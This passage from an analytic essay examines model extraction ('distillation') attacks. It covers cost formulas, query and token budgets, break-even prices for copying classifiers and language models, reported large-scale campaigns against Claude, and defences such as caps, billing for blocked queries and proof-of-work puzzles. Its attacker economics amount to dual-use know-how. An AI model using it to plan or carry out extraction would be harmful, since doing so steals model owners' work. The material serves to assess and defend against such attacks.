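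Guha and colleagues found something similar with ordinary text answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than the smaller QwQ-32B on several tests, by as much as 23 points, but students learned more from QwQ-32B. The student's average accuracy was 44.2% when trained on QwQ-32B's answers to code questions and 42.3% when trained on DeepSeek-R1's. For mathematics questions, the figures were 44.2% and 41.6%. Guha and colleagues did not test whether the capacity gap or something else about the answers, such as their style, caused the difference. An attacker who pays for the strongest available model therefore won't necessarily get the best surrogate.

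### Counting tokens instead of queries

Query counts for text are hard to compare because answers vary so much in length. A thousand one-word labels and a thousand worked solutions use the same query budget, but the solutions may contain thousands of times as much text. Providers of language models usually charge by the token as well. A more informative figure is the number of output tokens:

output tokens = number of queries × average answer length

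The experiments above cover a huge range on this scale. The third row assumes an average of 5,000 tokens per answer for illustration:

| Experiment | Queries | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MeaeQ, news topics | 960 | 960 labels |
| Llama benchmark, largest budget | 10,000 | at most 15.4 million |
| OpenThoughts, one test | 31,600 | about 158 million |

The OpenThoughts test has about three times as many queries as the largest Llama experiment but at least ten times as many tokens, so comparing them by query count would miss most of the difference in size.

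Token counts also show why an attacker needs to start with a capable surrogate. *Distillation Scaling Laws* uses 20 training tokens per parameter as a common rule of thumb for training a language model from scratch. By that rule, a model with 8 billion parameters would need 160 billion tokens, or 320 million answers of 500 tokens each. The Llama surrogate's developers had already done this training, so the attacker only had to adjust the trained model.

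Token counts can also mislead. Tokens within an answer are closely related, so a surrogate usually learns less from 300 tokens of one answer than from 300 tokens spread across ten. Longer answers don't necessarily help. When Guha and colleagues kept the eight longest of 16 answers to each mathematics question, the student's average accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 41.6% for randomly chosen answers. Attackers may also discard part of what they receive, as Model Leeching does, so the surrogate may train on far fewer tokens than the victim produced.

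Answers from separate queries may not be independent. Diao and colleagues propose a defence in which the service makes the same random choices when different accounts send similar prompts. In the simplest version, K accounts that each send T queries all receive the same T answers. The bound on the error from limited data then shrinks as 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large as it would be if the answers were independent, and the attacker pays for 50 times as many tokens as the surrogate can learn from.

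A paper on copying language models should report the number of different prompts, the number of answers to each, the total output tokens and the number of epochs. It should also give the untrained surrogate's score on every test.

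## Dividing a limited budget among queries, data and training

An attacker pays for a surrogate in several ways. The provider charges for each answer, inputs take money or effort to collect, and training takes computing time. For an attack with a fixed transfer set, the total is roughly

cost = B × (p + c + E × g)

where B is the number of queries, p the price of one answer, c the cost of collecting one input, E the number of epochs and g the computing cost of one training pass over one answer. The provider may also cap the volume, which limits B however much the attacker can spend.

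The best use of extra money depends on which cost is largest. If a long answer from a language model costs 5 cents, one training pass over it costs a tenth of a cent, and prompts are free, then going from 1 epoch to 10 raises the total cost by 18%, while buying ten times as many answers raises it tenfold. In the experiments with reasoning traces, repeating the same traces also helped more at first than adding new ones. The owner of a language model should therefore assume that a competent attacker will train on each answer many times before buying more.

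Queries to an image classifier can be so cheap that an attacker saves money by sending more free images instead of buying better ones. Oliynyk and colleagues found that 10,000 original CIFAR-10 images gave a slightly more faithful copy than 45,000 related images from CINIC-10. At Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, using the original images would save the attacker 35,000 queries, or $17.50. That is $0.00175 per original image, so if the originals cost more than that, sending the extra free images is cheaper. This no longer holds if queries are capped at 10,000, because the attacker can't make up for worse images by sending more of them. With 10,000 queries, the original images gave six points more fidelity than the CINIC-10 images.

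### When copying costs less than building

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* compares the attacker's costs with the owner's. It counts only inputs and labels:

cost = n × (price per label + collection cost per input)

The variable n is the number of training examples for the owner and the number of queries for the attacker. The attacker's price per label is what the provider charges for an answer. Copying saves money if the attacker's total cost is lower than the owner's.

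In the study's CIFAR-10 example, the owner pays for 60,000 labels, including those for the test images. These cost $2,400 at Amazon's price of 4 cents per label, and Google's labelling service would have charged $2,000. The study treats the photographs as free because anyone can collect such pictures from the internet. The attacker's break-even price per query is $2,400 divided by the number of queries.

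The study calculates this price for 20 million queries and for 3,000 queries, which is 5% of the data. The other two rows below use the same calculation for shares of the data at which the study reports the copy's accuracy. The victim's accuracy was 95.54%.

| Attack | Queries | Copy's accuracy | Break-even price per query | Cost at $0.50 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME, generated images | 20 million | 88.1% as published | $0.00012 | $10,000 |
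| Half of the victim's data | 30,000 | 92.09% | $0.08 | $15 |
| 10% of the victim's data | 6,000 | 79.21% | $0.40 | $3 |
| 5% of the victim's data | 3,000 | below 79% is likely | $0.80 | $1.50 |

The data-free attack loses money even at the very low price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, because it costs about four times as much as the labels it is meant to save. At that price, the attacker breaks even at 4.8 million queries, so the newer attacks that need 8 million would also lose money.

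The $0.80 figure is less convincing because it assumes that 5% of the data is enough to extract the model, when even with 10% the copy was still 16 points less accurate than the victim. An attacker who wants a copy within a few points of the victim needs about half of the data, which lowers the break-even price to $0.08. Starting from pre-trained weights would probably reduce the number of images needed.

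The model also leaves out the cost of computing time. This matters little for a small image classifier, but it understates the attacker's costs in DFME, which has to train a generator as well as a surrogate. For a large language model, it understates the owner's costs, because the computing for pre-training may cost far more than any labels. An attacker who starts from a free model avoids most of that cost, whether or not they send any queries.

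### The victim as a labelling service

The break-even price comes from comparing the attacker's bill with the cost of labelling all 60,000 images. But an attacker who already has 3,000 suitable photographs could pay people 4 cents per photograph to label them, or $120 in total. Querying the victim is the better choice only if it costs less than that or if training on the victim's answers produces a better surrogate than training on human labels.

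*Beyond Labeling Oracles* trained surrogates on the same images with the victim's soft labels, its hard labels and the true labels. Accuracy was nearly the same in all three cases. With 30% of the training data, the surrogates also learned at a similar speed. The study concludes that the victim serves only as a source of labels, which an attacker might get more cheaply elsewhere.

This seems to conflict with the review by Oliynyk and colleagues, in which every paper that compared hard and soft labels reported better surrogates from soft labels. The choice of queries probably explains much of the difference. Here the attacker queried the victim with the victim's own training images. The victim had already learned the true labels for these images, so the three sets of labels would have been very similar. Soft labels helped somewhat when the attacker had little in-distribution data and used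 very different images.

At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, labels from the victim model still cost one-eightieth as much as labels from a human. But for 3,000 photographs this saves only $118.50, a weak motive for theft. The study makes an exception for tasks such as medical diagnosis, where both data and labels are likely to cost more.

Frontier language models, the most capable ones available, are a much larger exception. Their answers can be long proofs or working programs that few people could write. Suppose an expert charges $50 for a worked solution, and a model writes one in 5,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens. The model's solution costs 5 cents, a thousandth of the expert's price. An attacker may want to use such a model only as a labelling service.

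Openly available models can also supply useful answers, as they did for Guha and colleagues, so comparing a commercial model with human experts overstates its owner's loss. That loss depends on how much more a surrogate learns from the commercial model's answers than from those of the best model whose developer permits such training.

### Three cases of exposure

An owner can estimate exposure by running test extractions on their own model. What to test depends on what the attacker is likely to have:

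| Case | Example on CIFAR-10 | What mainly limits the copy | What the owner should measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few queries, good data | 79.21% accuracy with 10% of the victim's data | Number of good inputs, and the surrogate's starting weights | Gain from the model's answers over human labels for the same inputs |
| Few queries, poor data | 78.51% accuracy with 10,000 diffusion images | How much answers to unfamiliar inputs reveal about the task | Fidelity on real task inputs after training on the closest public data |
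| Many queries, no data | 88.1% accuracy with 20 million generated images | Query volume and price | Time and money needed for millions of queries under current limits |

Volume limits do little against an attacker with good data. At 1,000 queries a day, an attacker who needs 3,000 queries finishes in three days, while one who needs 20 million takes 55 years. The owner should find out who else holds similar data, such as competitors or large customers. The owner should also train one surrogate on the model's answers and another on human labels. If the two perform about equally well, an attacker gains little from the model's answers that human labels wouldn't provide, and the data may deserve more protection than the interface.

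With poor data, the copy's accuracy depends on how the victim behaves outside its task. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* tested this by changing the victim to give its real answer only when it was confident about an input. Otherwise it gave a plausible fake answer, chosen so that similar inputs received similar answers. The attacker could send as many extra queries as the victim had training examples, or 20 million with DFME. The copy's accuracy fell towards, and sometimes below, what the attacker would have achieved without the extra queries.

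An owner could run the same test to see how much an attacker would gain from unfamiliar inputs. Using fake answers as a defence is riskier, because customers with unusual but legitimate inputs would also receive them. In the study's text task, the effect was weaker for queries made of Wikipedia sentences or random words, which the researchers attribute to how closely such queries resemble the real task data.

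An attacker with no data has to find useful inputs among a vast number of useless ones. The study estimates that a random image has a 0.00001% chance of falling within the CIFAR-10 victim's task. By that estimate, 20 million random images would include about two useful ones, which is why these attacks train a generator. Liang and colleagues also note that commercial services reject images of random noise at first, which slows attacks that start from such images.

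Owners can't rely on measurements of someone else's model to judge how easily their own can be copied. Using one dataset of faces, Liang and colleagues copied Microsoft's facial-expression service with 83.98% fidelity but Amazon's with 63.53%. One of several possible reasons they suggest is that Amazon sorts expressions into eight classes, while the dataset and the other services use seven. They also found that rounding the confidence scores weakened the attacks but did not stop them.

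### Alleged campaigns against language models

The largest alleged extraction campaigns combine many queries with good inputs, so they fit none of these cases. The companies involved usually call this distillation, a term that also covers the legitimate training described earlier.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying the capabilities of its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, and attributed over 150,000 to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax.

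The company reported much larger numbers in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The daily averages below assume that activity was spread over the whole period:

| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges claimed by Anthropic | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
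| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

Anthropic also claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent conversations between their own models and real users to Claude. If so, their inputs were very close to what a general assistant has to handle. The larger counts in September may reflect better detection as well as more activity.

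These volumes are very large by research standards. The count for Alibaba is over 120 times the 1.2 million examples in the final OpenThoughts dataset. Even the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February are nearly five times the number in a single OpenThoughts test.

An exchange is not necessarily a training example, however. Anthropic says Zhipu made over 3 million exchanges in ten days in June, mostly to clean up answers already collected. It also accuses Moonshot of passing its customers' requests to Claude, showing them Claude's answers, and saving at least some of these exchanges. The transfer sets may therefore be much smaller than the counts. The counts can also be too low, because a company can buy recorded exchanges from someone else, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

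US agencies make similar accusations but give less precise figures. In the summary of a joint advisory from September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and claim that it makes training a frontier model faster and cheaper.

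OpenAI has also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security, an online publication on law and national security. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his American company xAI had also used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

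All the exchange counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic is well placed to count requests because it has access to the traffic, but outsiders can't check whether it attributed them correctly. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's later claims in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

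The counts also don't show how much the copies gained from Claude's answers. Measuring that would require comparing them with the same models trained without those answers, a baseline the Llama benchmark also lacks. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it doesn't give the number of exchanges or the size of the gains. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they impose new restrictions.

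The dispute over DeepSeek's training costs has the same problem. The company reported spending $5.6 million. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies object that this leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. At the illustrative price of 5 cents per answer used above, a million answers would cost $50,000, and it would take 112 million to match the reported sum, so the price of the queries alone is unlikely to change the total much. The objection is stronger if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without the American models.

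### What cutting the budget achieves

The Straits Times reports that on 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had reduced the number of reasoning tokens collected in model extraction campaigns by about 90% to 99%. Reasoning tokens are the text Claude writes while working towards an answer, and Anthropic considers them the most valuable data for copying a model.

In Oliynyk and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for original images, the copy disagreed with the pre-trained victim on 4.56% of test images after 45,000 queries and on 11.06% after 5,000. A ninefold cut in queries thus multiplied the disagreement by only 2.4. The attacker lost little because random queries become redundant at large budgets. The same ninefold cut would probably hurt much more if the attacker started with only 1,000 queries.

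These figures can't be used to predict what Anthropic's safeguards achieve. The image curve is based on the number of random queries, whereas Anthropic counts reasoning tokens. An attacker who loses the reasoning may still get the final answers, so the number of queries might not fall at all. But if the reasoning makes the answers worth training on, losing 90% of it could harm the copy more than losing 90% of randomly chosen queries. There is also no reliable budget curve for language models, since more queries did not steadily improve the copies in the Llama benchmark.

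If the starting volume is high, a large percentage reduction can leave enough data for substantial training. Cutting the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba by a factor of 100 would leave about 1.5 million, more than the whole OpenThoughts dataset. This comparison is rough, since an exchange may contain no usable reasoning.

Anthropic's estimate also covers only the extraction from Claude that the company can recognise. An attacker may turn to another model. Zhipu gave up on copying the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, according to Anthropic's September report. A 99% reduction at one provider could therefore mean a much smaller reduction in the attacker's total supply.

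### Caps, prices and puzzles

A provider has other ways to make extraction harder, and the cost model helps to compare them. Anthropic's measures include account bans, usage caps and billing for blocked queries, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. If the provider blocks a share s of an attacker's queries but still charges for them, the price of each usable answer becomes

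effective price = p / (1 − s)

If 90% of queries are blocked but still billed, an answer that normally costs 5 cents costs 50 cents. That would make it too expensive to copy a cheap image classifier. But 50 cents is still far less than the $50 an expert would charge for a solution, so billing alone probably won't deter someone who wants to copy a frontier model.

Usage caps, by contrast, limit the number of answers regardless of price. But K accounts capped at T queries each can still send K × T in total. The defence by Diao and colleagues, described earlier, reduces what each extra account adds by giving different accounts related answers to similar prompts. In their tests, it lowered the accuracy of students that learned mathematics and programming from a large Qwen model. To make up for the loss, an attacker would need more queries per account, which the provider can more easily notice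 and restrict.

The US agencies also suggest making each answer less useful, for example by limiting the depth of reasoning or sending suspected attackers to a less capable model, Help Net Security reports. The second measure may need a large drop in capability to work, because a stronger model isn't always a better teacher and a slightly weaker one might teach just as well. In experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, additional traces no longer helped when they came from a much weaker teacher.

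All these measures can affect ordinary customers. Anthropic says its safety system has a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times. If that rate applies to individual queries, the system could mistakenly block up to 1,000 in every million legitimate ones. The Tribune reports that Anthropic also acknowledges turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

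Another option is a proof-of-work scheme, in which the customer's computer has to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. The puzzle takes computing work to solve, but the provider can check the solution almost instantly. Each puzzle causes only a minor delay, but the delays add up over millions of queries.

Suppose each puzzle takes ten seconds and an hour of processor time costs 5 cents. The work then adds about $0.00014 to the price of a query:

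| Attack | Queries | Processor time | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack with good images | 3,000 | 8.3 hours | $0.42 |
| Data-free attack | 20 million | 6.3 years | about $2,800 |
| Exchanges attributed to Alibaba | 151 million | 48 years | about $21,000 |

The added cost alone pushes the data-free attack past its break-even price of $0.00012, but it barely affects an attacker with 3,000 good images. A large company could easily afford the $21,000 and spread the work over many processors, so the puzzles protecting a frontier model would have to be far harder.

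The provider could instead set harder puzzles for queries that seem to reveal more about the model. Attacks that rely on strange or generated inputs would then take more computation, while most customers would still get easy puzzles. But an attacker with in-distribution data sends the same kinds of inputs as those customers, so the provider can't make that attack take much more computation without giving everyone harder puzzles.
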